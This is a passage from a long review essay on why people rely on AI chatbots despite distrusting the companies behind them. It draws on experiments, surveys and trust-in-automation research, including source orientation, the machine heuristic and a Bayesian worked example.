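That 61% needs careful interpretation because the last question was the one each student had been least sure about, and Jones and colleagues calculate that about 40% would have switched by guesswork alone. The students also gave their ratings after seeing the fifth answer, so some may have trusted the model more when they followed it than when they rated it. And because both numbers describe the whole group, the students who gave the lowest ratings could have been the ones who refused to switch.

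A third experiment used questions that students had answered correctly and with near certainty, so guessing alone would have led only about 3% to switch answers. Yet 21% switched to the answer of the model that had always been wrong, though the difference was not quite statistically significant. In both experiments, the share of students who switched was roughly 20 percentage points higher than guessing would explain when the model had a terrible record, and 55 to 64 points higher when it had a perfect one. By this rough estimate, the badly rated model had about a third of the well-rated model's influence.

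Trust can also rise without any visible change in behaviour. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment with 572 people, some of whom acted as advisors. The others decided how to divide a £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity, either without advice or after talking to ChatGPT or a human advisor. They rated ChatGPT as far more trustworthy than the human advisors, by 0.92 standard deviations. Yet average donations did not differ significantly: £25.80 after talking to ChatGPT, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 without advice.

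This doesn't prove that people ignored the advisor they trusted more. When advisors suggested an amount, the AI and the humans both averaged about £36, so someone who followed either would have given much the same. The two advisors would have had to recommend different sums to show how much weight people put on the advice.

Landes, Francis and Everett found in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* that participants rated human advisors as more trustworthy than language models, but the models persuaded them just as much about everyday moral dilemmas. The researchers distinguish between deferring to an advisor and being convinced by the reasons it gives. Someone can find an argument convincing without trusting its source, which may be why a low trust rating sometimes has little effect on whether people are persuaded.

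### Reliance outside the laboratory

Participants in an experiment are given a question and have little to lose, whereas people outside one choose what to ask and live with the result. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial with a representative sample of 2,302 people in the UK. Of the participants who discussed personal matters, such as their health, with GPT-4o for 20 minutes, 75% reported following its advice. The researchers asked them two weeks later, according to Popular Science's *Stop asking AI for life advice*, and the share was 60% for severe personal problems and high-stakes recommendations. These figures are self-reported, and some participants may have counted things they were going to do anyway.

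KFF's 2026 poll found that 29% of US adults use AI tools or chatbots for health information and advice at least monthly, up from 17% in 2024, ABC News reports. Most of these users (56%) are confident they can tell true health information from false when using chatbots. Someone with that confidence can consult a source they distrust because they expect to catch its mistakes. But the poll counts people who consult AI, some of whom may never act on what they read. The published figures also don't show how many regular users distrust AI companies.

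In the survey for Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), 44% of those who use chatbots for news trust the news they get from them, compared with 17% of everyone else. About 10% of people use chatbots for news. Together, these figures imply that about 22% of those who trust chatbot news use it, against 7% of those who don't. Despite this threefold difference, the correlation between trust and use across individuals is only about 0.2, because most people who trust chatbot news still get their news elsewhere. More than half of users did not say they trusted it.

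Even this modest link between stated trust and use may exist partly because using chatbots makes people trust them more. Enock and Margetts found that using language models was the strongest predictor of trusting their information. In *What Shapes User Trust in ChatGPT?*, Bouyzourn and Birch (2025) report that among 115 University of Edinburgh students, frequent users of ChatGPT rated their trust in it at 3.43 out of 5 on average, compared with 2.85 for infrequent users. Neither survey can show whether use or trust came first. In a second experiment, Colombatto and colleagues randomly chose which of 300 people received AI advice, and receiving it made people more confident in the AI.

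People who rely on chatbots might still be checking the answers. The Reuters Institute asked people in 27 countries and territories how often they click through to the original news source. Only 4% of all respondents said they always or often do so from a chatbot, compared with 19% from a search engine, but only 9% use chatbots for news. If the 4% all come from that group, a little over 40% of chatbot news users say they regularly click through. These users are also more likely than search users to say they click to verify the news or find out about its source. The institute warns that people may overstate this habit because it is respectable.

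In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) used a language model to classify 368,644 exchanges from chat logs in which a chatbot made a checkable claim or recommendation and the user replied. In 28.7% of them, the user asked for evidence or confirmation, or disputed the answer. In the rest, the user carried on without visible objection. While 31.9% of the answers appealed to research, experts or some other outside authority, only 1.33% included a written-out web address, so users often had no source to open.

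The true rate of checking could be higher or lower than 28.7%. The logs don't record clicks on sources or searches in another window, and they leave out a conversation's last answer if the user never replied to it. Many of the conversations came from people who had chosen to share them publicly. Nobody asked these users how much they trusted the chatbot, so the logs can't show whether distrustful people check more.

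### Why attitudes and behaviour separate

Part of the explanation is that pollsters ask about AI in general, while a user decides whether to rely on one answer. *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025) randomly assigned each respondent to questions about generative AI, AI in healthcare, AI in hiring or AI systems in general. An overall trust figure from such a survey therefore combines opinions of chatbots with opinions of software that screens job applicants. Trust also varies within one product. The Edinburgh students trusted ChatGPT most for coding and summarising, and much less for producing citations. A student who thinks of invented citations when surveyed may report low trust, then go back to using ChatGPT to fix her code.

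Checking also takes time, and a user who expects some errors may reasonably accept them. Let p be the chance she gives to the answer being wrong, L what an error would cost her, and c the cost of checking. If a check would reliably catch the error, it is worth making only when

p × L > c.

Suppose she asks how long to bake a loaf. A ruined loaf would cost her £3, and checking the answer would take time that she values at £2, so she should check only if she thinks the probability of a wrong answer is above two thirds. A user who puts the risk at 5% and one who puts it at 50% will both bake the loaf without checking, so their different levels of trust produce the same behaviour. If the translator with the tax form would lose £1,000 through a mistake, the same £2 check is worth making at any risk above 0.2%. Almost everyone should then check, including people who trust the chatbot a great deal.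 Trust affects whether people check mainly when the stakes are between these extremes.

Interviews suggest that people weigh convenience against accuracy. CJR's *AI Versus Accuracy?* (2026) describes a Northwestern University study of 20 people who use AI for news. They knew that the answers were imperfect but thought the convenience was worth it for most purposes, and they still went to established outlets for deeper research or high-stakes stories. Many did a quick check by looking for a name such as CNN among the citations, often without clicking on it. The study is too small to show how common this reasoning is.

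Users sometimes rely on an answer they doubt because the alternative is no answer. In *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), students who complained about AI's hallucinations and weak mathematics relied on it anyway, and one pointed out that it is the only option for someone stuck at 2 AM. Their position resembles that of the reluctant user facing a closed telephone line, except that the students' constraint is a deadline.

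But people do not always check advice when they have a reason to. Colombatto and colleagues removed an important step from each piece of AI advice and offered a $10 bonus for the most complete plan. The missing step appeared in 15% of the plans by people who had taken the advice and 30% of the plans by people who had declined it. Participants chose whether to take the advice, so those who declined may have been better planners. Confidence in the AI made no difference to whether people included the step, which suggests that doubtful users did not read the advice more carefully than confident ones.

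Finally, some people may say they distrust AI because it sounds prudent. Colombatto and colleagues told participants that AI can make mistakes, and Jones and colleagues told theirs to think critically about the advisor. After such a warning, a participant might give a low rating to show that she had been paying attention. People who want to look careful might also overstate how often they open sources, so surveys could exaggerate both distrust and checking. None of these studies tested this explanation, which would require comparing people's answers when they think they are being judged with their answers when they don't.

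## Why users treat the chatbot, not the company, as the speaker

Distrust of a company may also have little effect on reliance because users aren't thinking about the company when they read an answer. The translator who asks about her rent sees a reply from ChatGPT or Claude, and she may judge it as she would any adviser's. Communication researchers use the term "source orientation" for who or what a user thinks is speaking when a computer gives a message. If the translator thinks the chatbot is speaking, she has no reason to apply her opinion of its maker until something reminds her of the company.

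A user could see many things besides the chatbot as the source of its answers. In *Human-What Interaction?*, Solomon and Wash (2014) list the hardware, the browser, the servers, the engineers, the companies that developed the system, other people online and advertisers. They argue that nobody can engage with all of these at once, so users orient themselves to a few at a time. For a customer whose bank has replaced its telephone line with a chatbot, the list also includes the bank. He probably blames the bank for bad answers, since its name is on the page, and may never learn which firm built the language model.

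### Computers as social actors

In the 1990s Clifford Nass, Byron Reeves and their colleagues developed the "computers are social actors" theory. According to this theory, people automatically apply to computers the social rules they use with each other, even though they know computers have no feelings. The researchers took an established finding about how people treat each other, replaced one of the people with a computer, and reran the experiment.

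People give kinder answers to someone who asks about himself than to a third party who asks about him. In *The Media Equation*, Reeves and Nass (1996) tested whether people do the same with computers, using 22 experienced computer users. Each participant read 20 facts about Americans on a text-only computer and took a test, after which the computer displayed a message praising its own performance. Half then rated the computer on that same machine, and half on another across the room. Those who stayed at the same machine gave more positive ratings on 20 of 22 adjectives, and their ratings varied less. The groups were very small, at eleven people each, but Reeves and Nass found the same pattern when a paper questionnaire replaced the second computer and when recorded voices replaced the text.

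In a review of *The Media Equation*, Paul Dourish raises the concern that participants may have been polite to the person who wrote the program. Reeves and Nass had heard this from others, and they reply that no participant reported thinking about the programmer. This is weak evidence, because Reeves and Nass believe that people can't observe their own social responses to computers. The participants also denied being polite, and Reeves and Nass concluded that they had been polite without knowing it. Their better argument is that the participants who used two machines assumed that one programmer had written the software for both. If they had wanted to spare the programmer's feelings, they should have been just as kind on the second machine.

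### Telling users that they are dealing with a programmer

Sundar and Nass (2000), in *Source orientation in human-computer interaction*, tested two models of how users respond to computers. In one, the user responds to the computer as an independent source. In the other, the computer is only a channel, and the user responds to an unseen programmer or to an imagined person in another room.

In Sundar and Nass's first study, all participants had an identical interaction with a computer, but some were told that they were dealing with the computer and others that they were interacting with the software's programmers. The two groups responded significantly differently, whereas they should have responded alike if people already have the programmer in mind whenever they use a computer. The second study replaced the programmer with a "networker", a hypothetical person whom participants would be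 reaching through the computer, and the groups again differed. Sundar and Nass concluded that people normally respond to the computer itself.

The conclusion is plausible but goes somewhat beyond the comparison. A difference between the groups shows that "computer" and "programmer" mean different things to people. To find out which one users have in mind by default, one would need to compare the described groups with another group that received no description. The wording may also have misled participants. Someone who hears that she is "interacting with programmers" could imagine a person typing replies at that moment, whereas the channel model only requires her to remember that somebody wrote the program.

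A larger difficulty in applying the result to chatbots is that the participants knew nothing about the programmer and so had no reason for distrust. People can forget an anonymous programmer more easily than a company that is in the news every week.

Other experiments show that people don't treat computers entirely like people. Aharoni and Fridlund (2007) gave participants a mock job interview with an interviewer described as either a human or an artificially intelligent computer. The interviewer behaved identically in both cases, but participants showed more social behaviour when they thought it was human. Schechtman also challenged the theory, telling participants that scripted computer replies came from either a program or a person. These objections matter less here, because source orientation requires only that users attribute the words to the machine. A user could smile less at a chatbot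 than at a human adviser and still regard it as a separate speaker.

### The machine heuristic

In *Conceptualizing Sources in Online News*, Sundar and Nass (2001) gave 48 people the same six news stories and told them that news editors, the computer, other readers or the participants themselves had selected the stories. Participants judged the stories differently depending on who or what they were told had selected them. Sundar later described a mental shortcut that he called the machine heuristic. People who use it assume that a machine's output is neutral because machines have no opinions to promote and nothing to gain.

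If people think a chatbot has no motives, they could trust it while distrusting the company that built it. A person who distrusts OpenAI suspects the company of bad motives. But she would expect the chatbot's answers to be wrong only by mistake, so she might check them for errors but not for bias.

This doesn't fit easily with the theory that people treat computers as social actors. People know that other people have motives, so a user who treated a chatbot like a person should wonder about its motives. She may not wonder because she inconsistently sees the chatbot as both friendly like a person and impartial like a calculator. Whether or not she wonders about the chatbot's motives, she isn't thinking about the company.

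The assumption that chatbots are neutral is also wrong, because companies decide what their chatbots are trained to do. Gulati and Oliver (2026), in *Why do we Trust Chatbots?*, propose that users should think of a chatbot as a skilled salesperson whose objectives come from the organisation that deploys it. They cite OpenAI's announcement about advertising in ChatGPT as a reason for concern. Most people remember who pays a salesperson, so a user who thought of chatbots this way would apply her opinion of the company to every recommendation.

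### Name, persona and private conversation

The computers in these early experiments displayed plain text and had no names. *Anthropomorphism, Agency, & Ethopoeia*, an early study by Nass and colleagues, found that small cues were still enough to make computer-literate people apply rules such as that praise from someone else is more valid than self-praise. People also treated different voices as distinct agents. A change of voice could therefore create a new speaker in the user's mind even when the manufacturer stayed the same.

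Chatbots give users strong cues that they are the speaker, such as referring to themselves as "I." The wording of an apology can also affect who seems to be at fault. "I misread your order" puts the fault with the chatbot, while "our records were out of date" puts it with the company. *The Artificial Personality Model* (2026), which includes an experiment on how service-minded a chatbot seems, lists self-blame and company-blame separately. It would be worth testing with live chatbots whether users actually blame the party the apology names, since this experiment used a mock-up video.

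A product name gives users something to call this speaker. Someone who has used Claude every day for a year has hundreds of memories of Claude and perhaps none of Anthropic. A steady persona helps join those memories together, because the chatbot's tone on Friday matches its tone on Monday. Gulati and Oliver think consistency, fluent language, a sense of social presence, and ease of use produce trust in chatbots. They argue from earlier research and present no new data, so they can't show which of the four matters most.

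Gulati and Oliver also discuss the privacy of being unobserved. A text conversation has no facial expressions or gaze, so a user who asks the same basic question for the fifth time doesn't feel judged. They argue that this apparent patience makes people more willing to confide and to accept guidance, and they suspect that companies avoid giving chatbots faces for this reason. This would be hard to confirm from outside, but Reeves and Nass did find that adding voices made people no more polite than text alone did. Private conversation also means that nobody else is present to mention the company.

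Users may even come to see the chatbot as an ally. In an experiment with 56 people, Nass and colleagues (1996) told some participants that they and the computer depended on each other, and these participants conformed more to the information it gave. A user drafting a complaint with a chatbot's help is in a similar position. *The Man Who Lied to His Laptop*, a book by Nass and Corina Yen, describes a redesigned version of Clippy, the animated paperclip that irritated many users of Microsoft Office. The new Clippy took the user's side against Microsoft, even though the product's maker had not changed. Similarly, a user who asks a chatbot to list the faults of the company that built it, and gets a frank list, may come to trust the chatbot more and the company less.

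### Whether a visible company narrows the gap

If users see the chatbot, not the company, as the speaker, their trust in the two should differ less when they share a name. Sharing a name with a distrusted company should lower trust in the chatbot, while sharing one with a well-liked company should raise it.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) provide the most detailed evidence in *Users' Mental Models of Generative AI Chatbot Ecosystems*. They asked 21 Americans to book a New York hotel with Gemini and then with ChatGPT, or the other way round, using fake personal details. After each booking, participants drew a diagram of where their data went. Twelve of the 21 included Google in their Gemini diagram, but none included OpenAI in their ChatGPT diagram. The researchers sorted the diagrams by the chatbot's role.

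| Role of the chatbot | Gemini | ChatGPT | Did trust in Google extend to Gemini? | Had privacy concerns about Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the booking itself, exchanging data with the company | 4 | 0 | No | 4 of 4 |
| Passes data to the company, which does the booking | 4 | 0 | Yes | 4 of 4 |
| Is the same thing as the company | 4 | 0 | Yes | 4 of 4 |
| Deals directly with the hotel service | 9 | 21 | Company absent from the diagram | 8 of 9 |

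People who saw Gemini and Google as the same thing applied their opinion of Google to Gemini, whether it was good or bad. One man refused to give Gemini his payment details because of Google's record on privacy. A woman in the same group was fairly relaxed about sharing hers, "because Gemini is Google" and she already knew the company.

This supports the prediction, but it doesn't isolate the effect of a name. During most of the interviews, Google still called its chatbot Bard, so neither chatbot's name included its company's name. Google is also much better known than OpenAI, and the hotel service inside its chatbot was called Google Hotels. ChatGPT displayed the icon of Expedia, a separate travel company, and sent users there to finish the booking. Participants may have left OpenAI out because Expedia seemed to be the business they were dealing with.

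The last column of the table also fits the theory poorly. Eight of the nine participants who left Google out had privacy concerns about Gemini. If forgetting the company put people at ease, these nine should have been less worried than the other twelve. Only five of the 21 had such concerns about ChatGPT, but the familiar Expedia icon could explain that just as well as the absence of OpenAI could. The interviews were about data, so they provide little evidence about whether anyone doubted the hotel recommendations.

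Polls could test the effect of naming more cleanly. Laughlin's nine-point difference in net trust between ChatGPT and OpenAI covers only one pair of names. Pollsters would need to ask the same respondents about Meta and Meta AI, Google and Gemini, and OpenAI and ChatGPT, and compare answers only from those who know who makes each product. Even then, Meta and OpenAI differ in more than naming. An experimenter could remove those differences by telling all participants that Meta built a chatbot, then showing it to half of them under Meta's name and to the rest under an invented name.

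### Whether a reminder lowers trust

Source orientation also predicts that reminding users of a company they distrust will lower their trust in its chatbot's answers. Gulati and Oliver similarly argue that ignorance can sustain trust, and that telling users more about how companies collect data and train their models could make them more sceptical of chatbots.

Advertising is one reminder of the company behind a chatbot. *Ads that Talk Back* (2024) inserted personalised adverts into a chatbot's answers and asked users whether they trusted it. Some said they distrusted it because of the sponsored content, while others expressed a general trust or distrust of technology, or felt they had to check its answers. But an advert also gives the user a specific reason to think that the answer serves somebody else, which would lower her trust even if she had already been thinking about the company.

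A better test would keep the answer the same and change only the name beside it. Morris and Maes (2026) did this in *Same Feedback, Different Source*, which compared AI with human teachers. Their 148 participants followed a creative coding tutorial and received feedback from the same language model. The researchers attributed the feedback to an AI system that replied instantly, an AI system that replied after a delay, or a human teaching assistant who replied after the same delay. Matching the delay let them separate the effect of the supposed source from the effect of waiting.

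Researchers could use the same approach to show some users only a chatbot's name and others the company's name as well. Experiments with company labels are similar, although people notice a label more easily in a laboratory than in an app they open many times a day. The researchers would also need to record each participant's opinion of the company beforehand. Since more Americans trust OpenAI than distrust it, reminding users of the company might leave average trust in the chatbot unchanged or raise it, while lowering trust among those who rely on the chatbot but distrust the company. An average effect of zero would therefore not refute the theory.

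### Users who know who is behind the product

A rival explanation is that users know who makes the chatbot and don't think it matters for most questions. The translator might have had the company in mind the whole time and reasoned that it had nothing to gain by misleading her about rent.

*Computers are social actors*, Wikipedia's article on the theory, cites a study by Hong and Sundar in which people using cloud computing, where software runs on a provider's remote servers, judged the service provider rather than the machine in front of them. Chatbots also run on remote servers, so findings from 1990s desktop computers may not apply to them. But a chatbot also gives users a named speaker to judge, separate from both their laptop and the provider.

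Wang and colleagues' interviews also show that people can judge a chatbot separately from the company even when they remember who made it. One participant knew that Gemini belonged to Google but thought that Google had stricter rules for handling data than Gemini and might have a more secure database.

Someone who draws a diagram for a researcher is thinking much harder about the company than someone who wants a quick answer at midnight. Reeves and Nass say that people can think of a computer as a mere tool, but that this takes effort and tends to fail when they are tired or distracted. The same user could therefore forget the company most evenings and remember it when she reads about a data leak.

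The two explanations make different predictions about questions that don't mention the company's interest in the answer. Suppose a user asks ChatGPT whether data centres raise household electricity bills. OpenAI needs data centres and would benefit from a reassuring answer. If the user has the company in mind, she should trust this answer less than one about her rent, even if nothing reminds her of OpenAI. If she takes the chatbot to be the speaker, she should trust both answers about equally until OpenAI's name appears beside them.

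## Why competence is judged from use and motives from reputation

A user who remembers which company makes her chatbot could still judge the chatbot and the company separately, because she bases the two opinions on different evidence. She learns what the chatbot can do by using it. She can compare its answer about her rent with the tax office's guidance, and next month she can see whether the formula it wrote for her accounts works. But she can't watch the company decide what to do with her conversations, so she judges its motives from news reports, friends and the company's own announcements. A year of good answers could therefore improve her opinion of the chatbot while barely affecting her opinion of the company.

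The idea draws on research into automation, in which psychologists and engineers study people who supervise machines.

### Performance, process and purpose

The most influential account is a 2004 review by Lee and See, *Trust in automation*. They define trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help someone achieve her goals when she is vulnerable and the outcome is uncertain. People base this attitude on information about the automation's performance (what it does, including how reliable it has been), its process (how it works and whether its methods suit the situation) and its purpose (why its designers built it). Lee and See match these to ability, integrity and benevolence in trust between people.

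For the translator, performance is whether the tax answer was right. Process is whether the chatbot looked up the rules or only produced plausible text. Purpose is whether the company built the chatbot to help her or to keep her using it.

Lee and See argue that a machine has a purpose because it embodies its designers' intentions, even though it has none of its own. A user's opinion of the company could therefore affect trust in the chatbot. But they add that people often take purpose into account only if someone has told them what the designers intended. Operators in one experiment read a description of what their automation was for, and they began with a high level of trust based on purpose before they had seen much of its work. Chatbot users get conflicting descriptions. For example, a company may advertise a helpful assistant while a newspaper reports the company's plans to sell advertising.

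Lee and See also distinguish trust by its functional specificity. When specificity is high, a person trusts each part of a system according to what that part can do, and when it is low, she judges the system as a whole. Similarly, in workplace research that Lee and See cite, employees' trust in a supervisor depended on the supervisor's ability, integrity and benevolence, while their trust in the organisation depended on how supportive and just it seemed. An employee sees her supervisor every day but knows the organisation mainly through its policies. A user's position with a chatbot and its maker is similar, except that a supervisor, unlike a chatbot, can disagree with the organisation and protect her staff from it.

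### Faults in a pasteurisation plant

Much of the early evidence comes from a simulated milk pasteurisation plant. In *Trust in automation. Part II* (1996), Muir and Moray reported two experiments in which operators could leave equipment on automatic or control it by hand. Operators based their trust mainly on how competent the automation seemed. Any sign of incompetence lowered that trust, even a fault that didn't affect the plant's overall performance. Operators left equipment on automatic when they trusted the automation and otherwise controlled it by hand.

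Operators who distrusted one function of an automatic component also came to distrust another function of the same component, but not an independent component in the same plant. If chatbot users reacted the same way, someone who caught ChatGPT inventing a citation would also trust its code less. The Edinburgh students seem to have been more selective, since they trusted ChatGPT with code but not with citations.

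Lee and Moray used a similar plant to study how trust changes after a fault. Lee and See report that trust fell over several trials, then recovered slowly and incompletely after the fault ended. If the fault continued, trust fell until operators understood the problem and learned to work around it. They did not lose trust in the other automatic controllers. Operators also rated the plant separately on performance, process and purpose. Changes in how well it ran affected their ratings of performance, or what it could do, more than their ratings of purpose, or what it was for. Explaining the chatbot case requires a similar separation between the two judgments.

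In *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, John Lee (1992) found that operators' trust predicted their behaviour well. A model that combined their trust, their confidence in their own manual control and their individual biases explained between 60.9% and 86.5% of the variation in their use of three automatic controllers. Operators also monitored the automation more often when they distrusted it. Stated trust is a weaker predictor of chatbot users' behaviour, perhaps because a plant operator sees the result of each decision and can always switch to manual control. The translator may not hear from the tax office for years, and she can't work out the answer by hand.

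FORRT's *Trust in automation. Part II*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, records one attempt to repeat Muir and Moray's work, and it failed. Jieun Lee (2020), in *A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control*, repeated the experiments with 12 male students and later with engineering students. Muir and Moray had found that faith in the machine mattered most early on, but in the new experiments dependability was consistently the best predictor of trust. This casts doubt on their account of how trust develops. It has less bearing on whether distrust spreads between components, for which Lee and Moray's experiments provide separate evidence.

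A more important difference between the plant and a chatbot is that nobody had reason to think the plant's designers wanted the milk to spoil. The experiments show how people respond to a machine that might be incompetent, but not how they respond to a competent machine whose owner they distrust.

### When a fault in one part lowers trust in the rest

In the pasteurisation plant, people lost trust only in the part that failed, a pattern researchers call component-specific trust. With system-wide trust, a fault in one part also lowers trust in the others. *What Are the Predictors of System-Wide Trust Loss in Transportation Automation?* (Rice, Winter and colleagues, 2016) describes a simulated flight task in which Keller and Rice (2010) found the system-wide pattern. Participants flew an unmanned aircraft while checking two gauges for errors, and each gauge had an automated aid that was 100%,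 85% or 75% reliable. An unreliable aid on one gauge lowered trust in the reliable aid on the other.

With only two gauges, the unreliable aid was half of the system, so participants might reasonably have judged the whole system poor. Later experiments used four gauges and then eight, with only one faulty aid, and still found system-wide trust. With eight gauges, false alarms had a stronger effect than missed errors. Jackson (2026), in *Exploring System Wide Trust and Dependency Behavior Within an Aviation Environment*, similarly found that people trusted and used a perfectly reliable drone less when a second drone was unreliable.

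Rice and colleagues asked 94 Americans to imagine that the oxygen masks on their flight had dropped by mistake. People who read this trusted the autopilot, flaps, landing gear and video screens less than people who read about an uneventful flight. Another 120 people gave similar answers about a rental car with a faulty fuel light. An airline that neglects its oxygen masks may also neglect its landing gear, and respondents had no other information to go on. The devices are therefore not wholly unrelated, although the researchers treat the result as distrust spreading from one device to unrelated ones. A chatbot user could similarly reason that a company careless with private data is probably careless about testing its answers.

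Whether people judge the parts of a system separately may depend on how the parts are presented. Lopez, Watkins and Pak (2022), in *Enhancing component-specific trust with consumer automated systems through humanness design*, had 82 students control the lights in four rooms of a simulated smart home. Half used one voice assistant for the whole house, and half used a different assistant, with its own name and voice, for each room. Everything worked during the first 12 trials, but the living-room lights failed 40% of the time during the next 48. Students rated their trust from 0 to 100 after each stage.

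| Assistants | Living room, before and after | Average of the other rooms, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| One voice for all rooms | 47 → 21 | 46 → 65 |
| One voice for each room | 45 → 24 | 45 → 42 |

Students who heard four voices lost trust only in the living room. Among students who heard one voice, trust fell in the living room but rose in the other rooms, perhaps because those looked good by comparison. Lopez and colleagues consider whether these students were just correcting ratings that had been too low, since 46 out of 100 is low for lights that had never failed. However, students who heard four voices had seen the lights work just as reliably and did not raise their ratings. Use of the reliable assistants rose from 34% to 51% of trials with one voice and stayed at about 35% with four, but the difference between the groups was not statistically significant.

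Lopez and colleagues suggest several reasons why earlier studies disagree. Many of the experiments that found system-wide trust put people under time pressure or gave them a second task, which left them little freedom to treat each aid differently. Most were also short, while Lee and Moray's operators took part over several days. Chatbot users are more like those operators, because they work at their own pace and many have months of experience. Chatbots and the companies that make them also usually have different names, as the four assistants did. This suggests that users will tend to judge the chatbot and the company separately.

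If users judge the company and the chatbot separately, a privacy scandal will lower trust in the company but not in the chatbot's answers. The gap between the two can then last for years, and it widens whenever the product improves or the company gets bad press. If users treat the two as one system, the scandal should make them doubt the answers as well, and some will use the chatbot reluctantly or stop using it. But all these experiments started with a technical fault and measured trust in another device, whereas a privacy scandal involves a broken promise. If D'Cruz is right that doubts about goodwill spread further than doubts about skill, experiments with faulty gauges could underestimate how far a scandal would spread.

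### A worked example

Some simple arithmetic shows how far the two opinions can drift apart. Suppose a new user has no view about how often a chatbot is right. She gives it 50 tasks whose results she can check, such as spreadsheet formulas and train times, and 45 of the results are good. If she started out thinking that every level of accuracy was equally likely, her estimate of the chance that the next result will be good should be

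(good results + 1) / (tasks + 2) = 46/52 ≈ 0.88.

After 50 tasks, there is a 95% chance that the chatbot's true accuracy is between about 0.79 and 0.96. If the user had started out as sceptical as someone who had seen it get only 2 out of 10 tasks right, the same results would raise her estimate from 0.20 to 47/60, or about 0.78.

Now suppose that the news has left her thinking there is a 30% chance that the company is well-intentioned. Her odds are 3 to 7, and Bayes' theorem gives the rule for changing them:

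new odds = old odds × (chance of these results from a well-intentioned company / chance of these results from an ill-intentioned one).

A company that only wants her subscription has as much reason to get her spreadsheets right as one that wants to help her. If both are equally likely to produce 45 good results, the fraction is 1 and her estimate that the company wants to help her stays at 30%. Another 500 good results would not change that estimate. One report that the company had sold its users' conversations might halve it, without affecting her 0.88 estimate of the chatbot's reliability.

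The result depends on the fraction being 1, and real users may not believe it is. Lee and See say that people draw inferences from performance to process and from process to purpose. If the user thinks a well-intentioned company would be twice as likely to build such a good product, her odds become 6 to 7 and her estimate rises to 46%. Good answers would then improve the company's reputation too, although more slowly than the chatbot's. A user who thinks a manipulative company would work especially hard to seem useful might lower her estimate instead.

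The example also gives every result the same weight. Lee and See report that trust tends to reflect a system's worst behaviour, and that a small fault with unpredictable effects can reduce trust more than a large but constant one. One invented court case might therefore reduce trust more than its share of the 50 tasks would suggest.

People also judge competence from reputation. In one experiment that Lee and See cite, people responded more slowly to warnings after false alarms, but gossip that understated the false alarm rate counteracted this. Reputation matters most to people with little experience of their own, and a bad reputation can keep them from getting any. Lee and See describe how people don't use a system they distrust, so they learn little about what it can do and their trust has no chance to grow. Someone who avoids chatbots because of the companies never sees their results.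 This would make users trust the answers more than non-users do, as surveys find, even if both groups had started with the same opinion of the companies.

### Reasons that Reddit users give

Reddit posts show what people say without being prompted by a survey. Pessianzadeh and colleagues collected 230,576 posts about generative AI from 39 Reddit forums, written between November 2022 and June 2025. Five crowd workers labelled each post in a sample of 2,690, and the researchers kept the 2,227 posts on which at least three agreed. They used those posts to choose language models that labelled the rest. The models classified 31% of the posts as trusting, 26% as distrusting, 1% as both and 41% as neither.

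Trusting posts were mostly about whether the technology works. The counts imply that about 95% of them mentioned competence, 77% familiarity and 65% reliability, while only 11% mentioned integrity. Distrusting posts were also mostly about performance, with 88% mentioning unreliability and 28% dishonesty.

The figure for competence is much more reliable than the others. The researchers scored each model on how many of its labels were right and how many real cases it found, with 1 as a perfect score. When they counted a label as correct if any one annotator had chosen it, the best score in their main comparison was 0.97 for competence but only 0.26 for integrity and 0.35 for transparency. Integrity could therefore be more common than 11%. The familiarity figure is also doubtful, because most annotators agreed on it in only 176 posts, compared with 747 for competence. The language models may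 therefore have applied that label to many posts where most human readers would not.

Personal experience was the most common reason for both trust and distrust. Among the less common reasons, opinions of the companies appeared more often in distrusting posts, and general views of AI appeared more often in trusting ones. One would expect this if people credit the product for good results and mention the company mainly when they have a complaint. It also fits Morning Consult's finding that more Americans agreed that AI companies' products help people work than agreed that the companies' leaders are trustworthy. But the models assigned only one reason to each post, so a post that complained about both a wrong answer and OpenAI's conduct would count under only one of them.

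Users may not separate competence from integrity when they judge the chatbot itself. *The Decision to Verify* measured trust with four statements, including that AI chatbots are reliable and that they have integrity. Answers to the four were so consistent (a Cronbach's alpha of 0.93 out of a maximum of 1) that they seem to reflect one general impression. A user who finds a chatbot usually right could infer that it is honest, and still judge the company's honesty from the news.

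### Answers that users cannot check

The user could check the 45 good results, but she can't check many other answers. She may never learn whether a summary left out an important clause or whether a medical explanation was accurate, so she has to judge those answers by how good they seem.

Suppose that only 35 of the 50 results were correct, and that she noticed 5 of the 15 errors. She would still count 45 successes and estimate the chatbot's competence at 0.88, when its true accuracy was 0.70. More experience wouldn't correct this. After 500 tasks with the same rate of undetected errors, she would be much surer of nearly the same wrong figure. Chatbots may be especially likely to cause this mistake, because they write fluently whether or not they are right. A clear and confident explanation from a person is often a sign of knowledge, but a user who applies the same rule to a chatbot would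 mistake good writing for accuracy.

Deliberately looking for errors may not help much. In *How Probing for Problems and Bias Affects Perceptions of AI Chatbot Trustworthiness* (Tolsdorf, Luo and colleagues, 2026), 254 people in the United States tested a chatbot for problematic, questionable or unfair responses. They held 551 conversations, mostly on topics from their everyday use, and often failed to find the problems they expected. Afterwards they rated the chatbot more trustworthy than before, whether or not they had found any problems. People who had trusted it more at the start were less likely to report problems.

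Some increase in trust could be reasonable, since a sceptic who expected constant bias and found one odd answer has some evidence in the chatbot's favour. But the participants averaged only about two conversations each. If a chatbot showed a particular bias in one in 20 conversations, two conversations would miss it 90% of the time. Although the participants were looking for unfairness, they seem to have been impressed by the chatbot's competence. Tolsdorf and colleagues think that participants relied on surface cues, especially how well the chatbot performed and how useful it was, and treated its answers as deliberate and reasoned.

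Competence is harder to judge in politics, because a voter may have no agreed answer to check a chatbot's advice against. *Learn, Explore and Reflect by Chatting* (2025) reports interviews with people who had used a chatbot that compares political parties. Most of them knew something about the limits of language models, but few questioned the chatbot's claims. They called its answers plausible and neutral, and nobody could recall a specific falsehood or example of bias. One person who had never used a language model before and had a negative attitude to AI trusted the chatbot because it appeared competent. In the accompanying survey, 9.9% thought it portrayed some parties somewhat more positively and 1.6% thought it strongly favoured some. The others may have been right that it was balanced, but a subtly biased chatbot would also seem neutral.

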